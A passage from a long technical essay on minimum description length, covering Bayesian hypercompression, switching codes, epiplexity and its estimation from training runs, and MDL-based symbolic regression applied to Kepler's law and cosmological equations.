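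The same predictions did well when judged by code length. Bayesian inference predicts with a weighted average of many candidates. Their curves all pass near the origin and spread out elsewhere, so the average makes narrow predictions where the data have no noise and wider ones where they do. No single candidate can do this. The average can therefore compress the data better than the best candidate, even if every curve in it is worse than that candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The shorter code reflects a real regularity (the noise is uneven), but someone who wants to know the shape of the curve is worse off.

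Their proposed repair, SafeBayes, counts each observation as a fraction of one, which gives the data less weight relative to the starting probabilities. At a fraction of 0.4, for example, five observations count as two. SafeBayes chooses the fraction by going through the data in order and checking how well individual candidates, rather than their average, predict the next point. In the simulations it soon settled on the right number of variables, and it did only slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference when the assumptions were correct. Choosing the fraction by squared error on left-out points also worked, but choosing it by log-likelihood on those points failed badly because log-likelihood, the usual score, did not reveal the problem.

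Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose these data to cause trouble, and how often real data do the same is an open question. They also acknowledge, in the supplementary material to the 2017 journal version, that SafeBayes can't handle some problems of this kind. The standard method did eventually recover in the simulations as the data grew, but it needed more data with 100 variables than with 50, which suggests that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, concludes that more data generally doesn't fix the effects of a wrong model. Some of the methods Jewson reviews replace the log-likelihood with a different measure of error, so they no longer score models by code length. The most direct fix is a better candidate model, in this case one that lets the noise vary.

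### The best model so far and the best model from now on

Under the prequential code, a model that learns slowly carries its early mistakes in its total long after it has stopped making them.

The model with the shorter total code so far can be the worse one for predicting what comes next. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon and demonstrate it with the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the one before it, and another from the two before it. If the book used 60 different characters, the two-character model would have to estimate 216,000 probabilities instead of 3,600. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. After that the two-character model predicted better, but its total code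 length did not draw level until about character 310,000. Over the 210,000 characters in between, the simpler model still had the shorter total code but predicted worse, by an average of 0.19 bits per character.

They propose a code that can switch between models. It gives a starting probability to each possible schedule, such as "use the simple model for 100,000 characters, then the other", rather than to each model. With one of the priors they suggest, specifying that switching point takes about 33 bits, plus a few more for the rest of the schedule, and switching saves 40,000 bits. Because the code averages over all schedules, nobody has to know the right moment in advance. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of models times the length of the data.

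Some Bayesians objected that the fault lay with the models and that the analyst should find better ones. If the starting probabilities had expressed what the analyst really believed, the chance of losing 40,000 bits to a switching code would have been at most 2^−40,000. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable and that theirs were crude, but reply that people have to work with wrong models all the time and may as well get the best predictions out of them. That seems right for prediction, but their method doesn't suit problems where the number of candidate models grows exponentially with the sample size, as it can when an analyst chooses which of many variables to include.

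More data solves the problem for any two models, as it did after character 310,000. It may not solve it for an endless list of increasingly complex models, because by the time one model has caught up, a more complex one may already be predicting better. Van Erven and colleagues proved that in some such settings the predictions of their switching code improve at the best possible rate, while those of standard Bayesian averaging can improve more slowly. If one of the models is true, the switching code still selects it under fairly broad conditions.

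### Models that agree on the data but not on causes

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they exercise and whether they sleep well. Of these, 400 do both, 400 do neither, 100 only exercise and 100 only sleep well. In one model, half of people exercise, and exercise improves sleep, so that 80% of exercisers sleep well, compared with 20% of non-exercisers. In a rival model, half of people sleep well, and good sleep gives them the energy to exercise, so that 80% of good sleepers exercise, compared with 20% of everyone else.

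The two models match in the probability they give each possible answer. Each has three adjustable probabilities and encodes the survey in 1,722 bits. But the first model predicts that 80% of people would sleep well if a health service got everyone to exercise, while the second predicts that the share would stay at 50%.

In a third possible model, good general health causes both, so exercise would again leave sleep unchanged. This model can fit the survey equally well, but it needs five probabilities instead of three. A two-part code that uses about five bits for each probability would add ten bits to the model's total and reject it, even if it were true. The NML code would give all three models the same total, because it depends only on which distributions a family can produce, and these three families can produce the same ones.

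Surveying a million people instead of a thousand would not break the tie between the causal models. Recording more variables sometimes helps, because causal models can differ in which variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed. Often, though, several models still fit equally well. Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald, in *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes*, list predicting new data under the same conditions and generalising to different situations as separate goals, and say that no method can achieve all the goals of modelling at once.

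An experiment breaks the tie. If researchers assign 100 people at random to exercise and 80 of them sleep well, recording those results takes 72 bits under the model in which exercise improves sleep, and 100 bits under either of the others. Researchers can therefore use code length to choose between causal models, but only if the data include interventions for which the models predict different results.

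## Measuring structure apart from randomness

A code length adds the bits that describe a pattern to the bits that record random detail, and the total does not show how many there are of each. Of the three 10,000-bit strings that Grünwald compares, the coin tosses need the longest program, although they contain nothing to learn. The repetition of 0001 needs the shortest, since one line describes it fully. A measure of learnable structure should be low for both strings and high only for data whose regularities take a long program to describe, as those of a large library presumably do.

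### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1973 Kolmogorov presented a way to separate the two at a symposium in Tallinn. He never published the results, apart from a short announcement in 1974. In his scheme, a model of a string is a finite set of strings that includes it. To identify the string, one first describes the set S, which takes K(S) bits (the Kolmogorov complexity of the set). One then gives the string's position in the set, which takes log2|S| bits if the set has |S| members. The structure function h gives the fewest bits the position can take when the description of the set may use at most k bits:

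h(k) = the smallest log2|S| among sets S that contain the string and have K(S) ≤ k.

Suppose Grünwald's third string has exactly 2,000 1s among its 10,000 bits and no other pattern. If k is very small, the best available set contains all 10,000-bit strings, so h is 10,000. Another 14 bits are enough to state the number of 1s. About 2^7,213 of the strings have exactly 2,000 1s, so h drops to 7,213.

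Those 14 bits save nearly 2,800 bits. The description of the set can still grow, for instance by quoting the beginning of the string, but each extra bit then saves only one bit on the position, so the total stays level until the set has shrunk to the string itself. The amount of structure in the string is the smallest k at which the total reaches this level. The 7,213 bits still needed for the position at that point are the string's randomness.

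Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, makes the same split with programs instead of sets. A description consists of a program p and an input d from which p prints the string. The sophistication of the string is the length of the shortest p among all pairs whose total length is within a small allowance of the minimum. Koppel required p to halt on every input. Without that rule, p could be a small general-purpose interpreter with all the content moved into d, and every string would have the same low sophistication.

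### Why unlimited computing time is a problem

No program can compute either measure for every string, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin proved that any given formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above it. Since a string can't be much more sophisticated than it is complex, nobody can prove that a particular string has a sophistication of a million bits, even though such strings exist.

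A more basic difficulty is that both definitions let programs run for any length of time. Much of what looks complicated is the output of a short program that would take too long to run. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2026) gives the example of all the theorems that the proof-checking program Lean would accept. A short program can list them by going through every finite string in order and keeping the ones that pass. By either definition, mathematics therefore has almost no structure, even though a student would need years to learn to guess which statements are provable.

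Adding a time limit to sophistication makes it useless. An interpreter with a built-in timer halts on every input, so it satisfies Koppel's rule. It can also print any string from that string's shortest fast program, so no string's time-limited sophistication can exceed the interpreter's length.

### Epiplexity

In January 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure called epiplexity, which combines a time limit with the two-part code of MDL. They consider every program P that can do two things within T computing steps: calculate the probability of any possible data set, and generate data sets with those probabilities. From these they pick the program P* that minimises

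|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the data set, treated as a random draw from its source, and E is the average over such draws. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The other term, E[log2 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, meaning the bits that still look random to that program. It puts a number on noise as an observer with limited computing power experiences it.

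The timed interpreter is no longer a problem. A program would have to try an enormous number of inputs to calculate the probability that the interpreter assigns to a string, and this would take too long for the program to qualify.

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy give the expected results in simple cases. For n coin tosses, the best available program is a tiny one that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. For a source that prints either 010101… or 101010… with equal probability, both are small.

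A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the entropy of the output is only 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. By these older measures the string is almost entirely predictable, yet an observer without the seed can predict practically none of it. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a secure generator and any observer limited to a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, the time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of the full million and the epiplexity is close to zero.

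The proof turns any successful compressor into a test for randomness. Given a fast program P, the test checks whether P encodes an n-bit string in at least t bits fewer than n, which means giving it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with a probability of at most 2^−t. The generator's output can't pass noticeably more often, or the test would distinguish it from random strings. Adding up 2^−t for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 1, so P can save at most about one bit on average.

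This result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues also proved that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, but this is a weak lower bound. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much structure real data contain.

Their simplest experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the networks learned almost at once, so both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 produces output that looks random. The networks learned nothing from it, and the time-bounded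 entropy was as high as it could be. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide. The networks kept improving on it as they trained, and the epiplexity was high. Each rule fits in a single byte, so the length of the generating program would not have distinguished them.

Epiplexity depends on how much computing power the observer has. In another experiment with rule 54, it rose as the computing budget grew, then fell abruptly once the budget was large enough for a network that wrote out intermediate states. This network had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, which takes a much shorter program than a catalogue of shapes and collisions. An observer with less computing time may therefore need a longer description of the same data than one with more.

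### Estimating it from a training run

Nobody can search through every program that runs within a time limit, so researchers search among neural networks instead. They count the bits needed to reproduce a network's training rather than the bits needed to write down its weights.

The simpler method starts with the prequential code, whose total covers both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the finished network would need for the same data leaves an estimate for the network alone:

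Σ [log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where Z_i is the i-th item, P_i is the network just before it trains on that item, and P_M is the finished network. This is the regret again, or the area between the curve of the training loss (the bits each item takes) and its final level. For persistence in the forty-day weather record, it came to 2.7 bits. Coin tosses give a flat curve with no area beneath it. A trivial pattern gives a curve that drops at once, which also leaves little area. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

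This estimate needs only an ordinary training run, but Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that it is not the length of any real code, so nobody could rebuild the network from that many bits. The two totals are also only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything.

Their own method, requential coding, does describe the network alone. It uses a teacher network, which trains on real data, and a student network, which trains only on data that it generates itself:

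1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a random seed that sender and receiver share.
2. The sender picks one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate. The receiver generates the same batch from the seed, and both train their copies of the student on it.

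The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. For a large batch, the number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is the extra bits needed to encode the teacher's data with the student's probabilities. Suppose the data are coin tosses, and the teacher gives heads a 90% probability while the student gives it 60%. The code then takes about 0.33 bits a toss, and almost nothing once the student's probability matches the teacher's. A prequential code would take 0.47 bits a toss even if the network had learned the coin's bias perfectly, because it has to record how each toss landed.

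Researchers calculate the length of this code without sending anything. A real sender would have to search through exponentially more candidates as the divergence grows, but the calculation takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues used both methods and found that the area estimate is typically several times larger than the other. The two methods mostly rank data sets by structure in the same order, although this is not guaranteed.

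Even the stricter code probably overestimates the amount of structure, because its length can only grow. Qiu and colleagues note that it still includes whatever the student learned early and later forgot.

### Text, chess and pictures

Finzi and colleagues used the teacher-student code to compare web pages from OpenWebText, chess games from Lichess, and 32-by-32-pixel greyscale pictures from CIFAR-5M. The networks read the web pages and chess games one character at a time and the pictures one pixel at a time.

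Each data set had five billion tokens (characters or pixels). (The paper's text and experimental details list five billion, but a figure caption lists one billion.) The time limit was 6×10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and applying it to the data set takes two more per parameter per token. The largest networks had 160 million parameters, so training one on five billion tokens and applying it to five billion takes 6.4×10¹⁸ operations, which is roughly the limit. The researchers looked for the combination of network size and training length that gave the shortest total description.

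The text had the most structure, followed by the chess games and then the pictures. The pictures had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, mainly because the exact value of each pixel is hard to predict. This supports the earlier concern that pixel noise would far outweigh a picture's contents in the total.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison of text and pictures in July 2026, again with five billion tokens each, and added random strings and endlessly repeating ones. Text again scored above pictures, and both scored far above either kind of string. The full prequential code had similar total lengths for text, pictures and random strings, so total code length would not have revealed the difference. The two teams share members and used similar methods, so this is more a check on the method than an independent confirmation.

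For much larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues turned to scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the code length per token that would remain however large the network and its training data became. N₀, D₀, α and β are constants for each kind of data. With these formulas they estimated the area under the loss curve for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, about as many operations as it took to train Meta's large language model Llama 3 70B. Language again had the most structure and images the least.

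The formula also gives a limit that the estimate approaches as computing power grows. For a data set of M tokens, it is

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · M^(1−β).

With the constants that Finzi and colleagues used and a trillion tokens, the limits work out as follows:

| Data | Structure (billions of bits) | Share of all the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32×32 coarse tokens | 14 | 0.3% |
| Video, coarse tokens | 7 | 0.4% |
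| Images, 32×32 pixels | 5 | 0.15% |

Structure accounts for a small share of the bits even in text. About 97% of the bits in a trillion tokens of writing would still record which of many plausible words each author happened to choose. Text differs from pixels in the amount of structure, which is about 18 times as large in text.

Coarse tokens come from vector quantisation, which replaces each patch of an image with the most similar entry in a fixed list. This discards fine detail, yet the structure in a trillion tokens nearly triples. Finzi and colleagues think this is because the networks can then focus on the larger features of the picture. Part of the increase may also arise because each coarse token stands for a whole patch, so a trillion of them cover many more pictures than a trillion pixel values do, and larger data sets generally contain more structure. The comparison with text has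 the same weakness, because there is no natural way to decide how many pixels should count as one piece of a word.

The constants are also uncertain. For images made of pixels, the fitted value of β is 0.57 at 8×8, 0.82 at 16×16 and 0.40 at 32×32, with no obvious reason for the variation. An 18-fold gap is large enough to tolerate considerable error, and text also ranks first in the direct measurements. Smaller differences, such as the one between video and images, are less certain.

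### What the measure can be used for

MDL is used to choose the best model for a given dataset. Epiplexity measures how much an observer with a given computing budget can learn from the data. It does not rank models, and using it that way would give odd results. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with shorter requential codes than smaller ones, because they learn more from each example. So if two networks have equal losses on the same data, the one with the longer code is the less efficient learner. To choose between two models of the same pictures, a researcher still has to compare their total code lengths, which include the random 99% of the bits.

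A more natural use is choosing training data, in the hope that a network that has had to learn more will be better at other tasks. Finzi and colleagues tested this by writing out the same chess games in two ways, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but guessing the moves from the position requires some understanding of how games develop. The position-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

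The researchers then gave networks trained on each version 50,000 examples of two new tasks, both of which depend on understanding positions. The two networks did about equally well on chess puzzles, which ask for the best move, but the one trained on the position-first games was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

Adaptive Data Optimization, a method for selecting training text, provides further support. It favours the kinds of text on which a language model's loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on a set of seven tasks when trained on text chosen this way, and that text also had higher estimated epiplexity. But this was a single comparison, and choosing text on which the loss is falling fast tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve almost by construction.

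Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of what the structure is about. A program that describes the texture of grass counts as much as an equally long one that describes animals.

A related approximation shows that representations with the same amount of measured structure can differ greatly in usefulness. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a quick substitute for epiplexity that scores a network's internal representation of images. They proved that two representations can have identical scores even though a simple classifier can sort the images perfectly using one and can only guess at chance level using the other. They also trained networks on 1.3 million unlabelled photographs and tested them with a linear probe,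 a simple classifier that learns to name the main object from a frozen network's internal activations. The best network got 7.0% of the photographs right. Another got 3.3%, although a fixed observer that saw parts of each image could predict its representations far more accurately than the best network's. Both accuracies are very low, and the substitute is not epiplexity itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

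Finzi and colleagues also define conditional epiplexity, for cases where the task is known. It is the length of the best time-limited program for predicting one thing from another, such as a picture's label from its pixels. The program does not have to predict the pixels themselves, so grass and camera grain add to the score only if they help to predict the label. However, someone has to decide in advance which labels matter and collect them.

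## Choosing equations in physics

Compression works best where measurements are precise and a short formula accounts for most of their digits, as in much of physics. Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619, is short enough to work through in full. It relates a planet's period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, to its average distance from the Sun. With periods in years and distances in multiples of the Earth's distance, the square of the period equals the cube of the distance. The period is therefore a × √a, where a is the distance.

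### Kepler's third law in bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the eight planets' distances from the Sun, and the sender wants to transmit the orbital periods to four digits. Without a rule relating period to distance, each period takes log2(10,000), or 13.3, bits for its digits and 2 more for the position of the decimal point, which has four possibilities. The eight periods take 122 bits in total.

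With the rule, the sender transmits the formula and then corrects its mistakes. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a list of 16 symbols, so each symbol takes 4 bits. The formula's four symbols (×, a, √ and a) take 16 bits. The receiver calculates each period to four digits, and the sender transmits the error as a row of 1s, one for each unit in the last digit, followed by a 0. If there is an error, one more bit gives its sign. A correct prediction therefore takes one bit, an error of one unit takes three, and an error of four units takes six.

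| Planet | Distance | Recorded period | Period from the rule | Error in last digit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 0.2408 | 0 | 1 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 0.6151 | +1 | 3 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 | 0 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 | −1 | 3 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 29.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.02 | 84.06 | −4 | 6 |
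| Neptune | 30.07 | 164.8 | 164.9 | −1 | 3 |

The corrections take 19 bits and the formula 16, so the total is 35 bits instead of 122. Of the eight planets, only the Earth fits by definition, because it sets the units. The result also doesn't depend much on which symbols are available. With a thousand to choose from, the formula would take about 40 bits and the rule would still save more than 60.

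The rule saves about 13 bits per planet, so two planets are enough to offset the 16 bits needed to state it. A law with an R² of 0.01 would need more than two thousand observations to offset the same 16 bits.

Some of the remaining errors arise because a planet's period also depends slightly on its own mass, as Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which shortens its period by 0.05% and brings the prediction down to the recorded value of 11.86 years. This correction would save two bits but take many more to write down, so for these eight numbers MDL selects Kepler's rule over Newton's more accurate one. Newton's theory would save far more bits on a century of daily planetary positions.

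### Programs that look for formulas

Kepler found his rule by hand. Symbolic regression automates the search, with a program looking for both the formula and the constants in it. Many of these programs measure error and complexity on separate scales. They list the most accurate formula of each length and pick the "elbow" of the list, the point after which extra length adds little accuracy. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that this method can never choose a constant as the formula, because a constant is the shortest possible formula and so is always at one end of the list.

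Description length avoids the problem by measuring error and complexity in the same unit. *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020) introduced a program that scores formulas this way. It starts with a formula, changes a piece of it at random, refits the constants and recalculates the total length. The program keeps the new formula if the total length is shorter. If the total is d nats longer, the program keeps the new formula with probability e^−d, which lets the search escape from formulas that no small change can improve.

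The length of a formula in this program depends on how often each operation appears in 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia. If operation o appears n times, it adds

α·n + β·n²

nats, where α and β are constants for that operation. Addition is common, so it adds little, while rarer functions add more. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that some such charge is unavoidable. Long formulas vastly outnumber short ones, so treating all formulas as equally likely at the start would amount to expecting a long one. This is the program that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues used to show that a true formula abruptly becomes unlearnable above a certain level of noise.

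*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) assigns k·log2(n) bits to a formula with k symbols of n different kinds. The classical formula for kinetic energy, m × v × v / 2, has six symbols of four kinds, plus the number 2, and takes 13.6 bits. By the same measure, a × √a takes 6.3 bits. This is less than the 16 bits above because it leaves out the bits needed to specify which three kinds of symbol the formula uses.

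In AI Feynman, constants take many bits to describe unless they are simple. A whole number m takes log2(1 + |m|) bits, and a fraction takes the bits for its numerator and denominator. Any other number takes enough bits to state it to about nine decimal places. If the program fitted Kepler's law as a power of *a*, the exponent 1.5 would take about 31 bits as a decimal but only 3 as the fraction 3/2. The program therefore tries rounding each fitted constant to a nearby whole number or fraction.

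To search efficiently, AI Feynman trains a neural network to approximate the unknown formula, then uses the network to look for ways to split the problem. For example, the network's slopes may show that two inputs affect the output only through their product, so the program can replace them with a single input. Once the pieces are small enough, the program tries all short formulas in order of length and rejects most of them after checking a few data points.

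Udrescu and colleagues tested the program on 100 physics formulas, adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the data. It recovered all 100 with noise of 0.0001, 88 with noise of 0.01, and 73 with noise of 0.1, the highest level tested. As the noise grew, the correct formula's advantage in accuracy shrank until simpler approximations did just as well. Their previous program, which used arbitrary accuracy thresholds instead of description lengths, recovered 39 at 0.01 and none at 0.1. The new program also had better ways of splitting formulas, so description length may explain only part of the improvement.

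AI Feynman measures a formula's accuracy and length in bits but doesn't add the two together. It reports every formula that no other formula beats on both. For kinetic energy it found four, including Einstein's formula and the classical one, and a physicist may well want both of these because the classical formula is a good approximation at low speeds.

In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) try every formula up to a given length, to avoid the risk that a search will miss the best one. With one input variable and a set of eight symbols, there are 5.2 million valid formulas of up to ten symbols. Many of these are the same formula written differently, which leaves 134,234 to consider. Increasing the maximum length by even one symbol multiplies the work several times, so the method suits only short formulas.

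They charge for symbols in the same way as AI Feynman, but they let the data decide how precisely to state each constant. Rounding a constant to a coarser step Δ saves digits but makes the predictions slightly worse. If I measures how sharply the fit deteriorates as the constant moves away from its best value, rounding adds I·Δ²/24 nats to the errors on average, while stating the constant takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats plus one bit for its sign, where θ is its value. The total is smallest when

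Δ = √(12/I).

At this step size, rounding adds half a nat to the code length of the errors. The more tightly the data constrain a constant, the more digits it gets. Bartlett and colleagues consider this fairer than AI Feynman's fixed precision, which heavily penalises any constant that isn't a simple number.

*(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reports a standard test with 100,000 noiseless points, in which an exhaustive search found a seven-symbol formula for the bell curve. The formula's two fitted constants, 0.6065 and 0.3989, are 1/√e and 1/√(2π). Only one of five other programs found the curve, and its formula was unnecessarily long. This was a single test, run by the method's own developers, but it shows that an ordinary search may give a poor result because it misses a better formula.

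### When the accepted equation is not the shortest

Bartlett and colleagues then turned to a real problem, the expansion of the universe. The standard theory describes it with the Friedmann equation, in which the square of the expansion rate is

c₀ + c₁(1 + z)³.

The redshift z measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched light on its way to us, so a higher z means an earlier time. The constant c₀ represents dark energy and c₁ represents matter. One data set had 32 measurements based on the ages of old galaxies, with errors of about 20%. The other had 1,590 supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance.

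In both cases the Friedmann equation lost to a simpler formula. Converted to bits and rounded, the lengths were:

| Data | Formula for the squared rate | Errors | Symbols | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy ages | c(1 + z)² | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| Galaxy ages | Friedmann | 11 | 18 | 5 | 34 |
| Supernovae | c(1 + z)^(1 + z) | 1,019 | 10 | 7 | 1,036 |
| Supernovae | Friedmann | 1,013 | 18 | 13 | 1,043 |

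The Friedmann equation fits both datasets better than the winning equations do, but not by enough to make up for its length. It ranked 39th on the galaxy data, 10 bits behind the winner, and 37th on the supernovae, 7 bits behind. Those gaps correspond to odds of about 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 in favour of the winners.

Few cosmologists would accept those odds, with good reason. The winning supernova formula resembles the Friedmann equation at low redshift because matter happens to make up about a third of the universe's energy, which makes the two formulas agree up to the z² term. Most of the data have redshifts below 1. The odds also count only the evidence in this data set. The Friedmann equation follows from general relativity, which physicists have already tested on many other phenomena, so they don't have to justify it from these 32 measurements alone.

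Bartlett and colleagues simulated galaxy measurements from the Friedmann equation to find how many it would take for the equation to give the shortest description. It took about a thousand with errors of 20% and a few hundred with errors of 10%, while ten were enough with errors of 5%. One would therefore expect some other equation to give a shorter description of the 32 real measurements even if the Friedmann equation were exactly right.

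Ranking by accuracy alone would have been worse. Even a more flexible version of the Friedmann equation, with an adjustable exponent in place of the 3, ranked 829th on the galaxy data and 202nd on the supernovae, behind long, hard-to-interpret formulas. A program that keeps only the most accurate formula of each length could therefore discard the true one.

Desmond's 2025 review describes a similar result for galaxies. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen dark matter, while a rival theory called MOND changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. The search found many formulas that described the observed accelerations in fewer bits than MOND's, and most of them behaved differently from MOND at the lowest accelerations. But the search gave the same result on data simulated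 from a MOND formula, so the result doesn't count against MOND.

The most extreme case is inflation, a burst of expansion that many cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. Theories of inflation differ in their formula for the energy of a field φ, and effectively only three measured numbers are available to test them. The formula that gave the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond thinks is unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particles. He then replaced the fixed number of bits per symbol with one based on a catalogue of published inflation theories, so that combinations familiar to physicists took fewer bits. The best formula became c₀(c₁ + (log φ)²) with one set of operations and c₀φ^(c₁/φ) with another, because with only three numbers to explain, the choice of language determines the result.

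### Whether laws compress data at all

Some philosophers doubt that laws shorten data. James McAllister argued in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003) that every measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern, so sets of measurements are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can print them. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 with theoretical arguments and evidence that real data sets can be compressed. McAllister responded to them in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005).

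The planets show that McAllister's argument is only partly right. Disturbances limit how far data can be compressed, but they don't prevent compression. Kepler's rule leaves errors that it cannot predict, and the message has to include the 19 bits that encode them. But a disturbance in the last digit does not make the first three unpredictable. If astronomers recorded the periods and distances to ten digits instead of four, the list of periods would take 282 bits. The rule would still save roughly as many bits as before, though that would be about a third of the total instead of 71%.

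It is also hard to know that a disturbance has no pattern. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century could not explain small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Neptune's gravity was causing them, and in 1846 astronomers used the irregularities to find the planet. Even if a large data set were incompressible, nobody could prove it, by Chaitin's theorem.

McAllister has a better case if compression means a complete program that prints the data. The 35-bit message for the planets can't be read without instructions, such as how to calculate a square root and apply the corrections. In an ordinary programming language, those instructions could easily take more than the 87 bits saved, so eight periods are too few to prove compressibility in this strict sense. But the instructions stay the same length as the table grows. Compressing the separately measured periods of a thousand asteroids,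 given to similar precision, would save about 13,000 bits, which is more than the instructions would take.

Some philosophers define the laws of nature as the algorithms in the best compression of all empirical data. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, also objects that the universe as a whole appears to be incompressible, which would undermine that definition. Choosing between theories of planetary periods requires only that some theories shorten this table more than others.

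### Starting conditions and chaos

The Kepler calculation assumed that the receiver already had the distances. Sending them would take another 122 bits, which the rule does not reduce. With the rule, the complete table of distances and periods takes 157 bits instead of 245. Kepler also tried to explain the distances by fitting the five regular solids between the planets' spheres, but he was wrong. The distances depend on how the solar system formed, and no short law gives them.

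In *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017) make a general argument against the idea that science is a way of compressing data. A law of motion gives the future only when combined with a starting state, and typical starting states are incompressible. A few digits for a pendulum's starting angle and speed are enough to predict many swings, but predicting a chaotic system far ahead takes many more digits because small differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

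One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the digit that crosses the point. Starting from 0.11010000, the next values are 0.1010000, 0.010000 and so on. Every digit of the starting number eventually moves to the front, so the sender must send one more digit for each further step the receiver is to predict.

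Suppose the sender transmits 1,000 successive values to ten binary digits each. A plain list takes 10,000 bits. With the rule, the sender needs to transmit only the starting number to 1,009 digits, which saves about 90%. But if the sender transmits only the first digit of each value, the list and the starting number both take 1,000 bits. The rule then saves nothing, although it is exact and the measurements contain no errors. The digits look random despite the simple rule behind them, as the output of a pseudorandom generator does, but here the randomness comes from the starting number, so more computing power would not remove it.

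So Chibbaro and Vulpiani are right that knowing the law behind data does not always make the data compressible. How much this matters depends on the system and on how closely people observe it. Even the planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow by a factor of e only about every five million years. Each further 3.5 million years of prediction therefore requires roughly one more bit of precision in the starting positions, which is negligible for any table that astronomers have compiled.

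They also argue that much of the work in science comes before compression, because researchers must first discover which quantities describe the system. For example, a pendulum's position alone does not determine its next position, since the pendulum could be swinging either way. A long enough record of one quantity can in principle reveal the missing ones, but in practice this works only if the system is known to follow a deterministic law and has no more than about five or six dimensions. This difficulty doesn't arise for the formula-finding programs, because the user chooses their input variables.

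Their broader claim, that laws are more than summaries, is harder to assess with a code. Newton's laws cover falling apples, tides and comets as well as planets. MDL can favor them for this breadth if the database includes all these phenomena, because the laws then need to be described only once. If the database contains only planetary periods, Newton's theory has no advantage over Kepler's rule.

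### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same point with a neural network trained only on orbits. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million parameters, and its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. This saves at least 6.6 bits per coordinate by the Gaussian formula.

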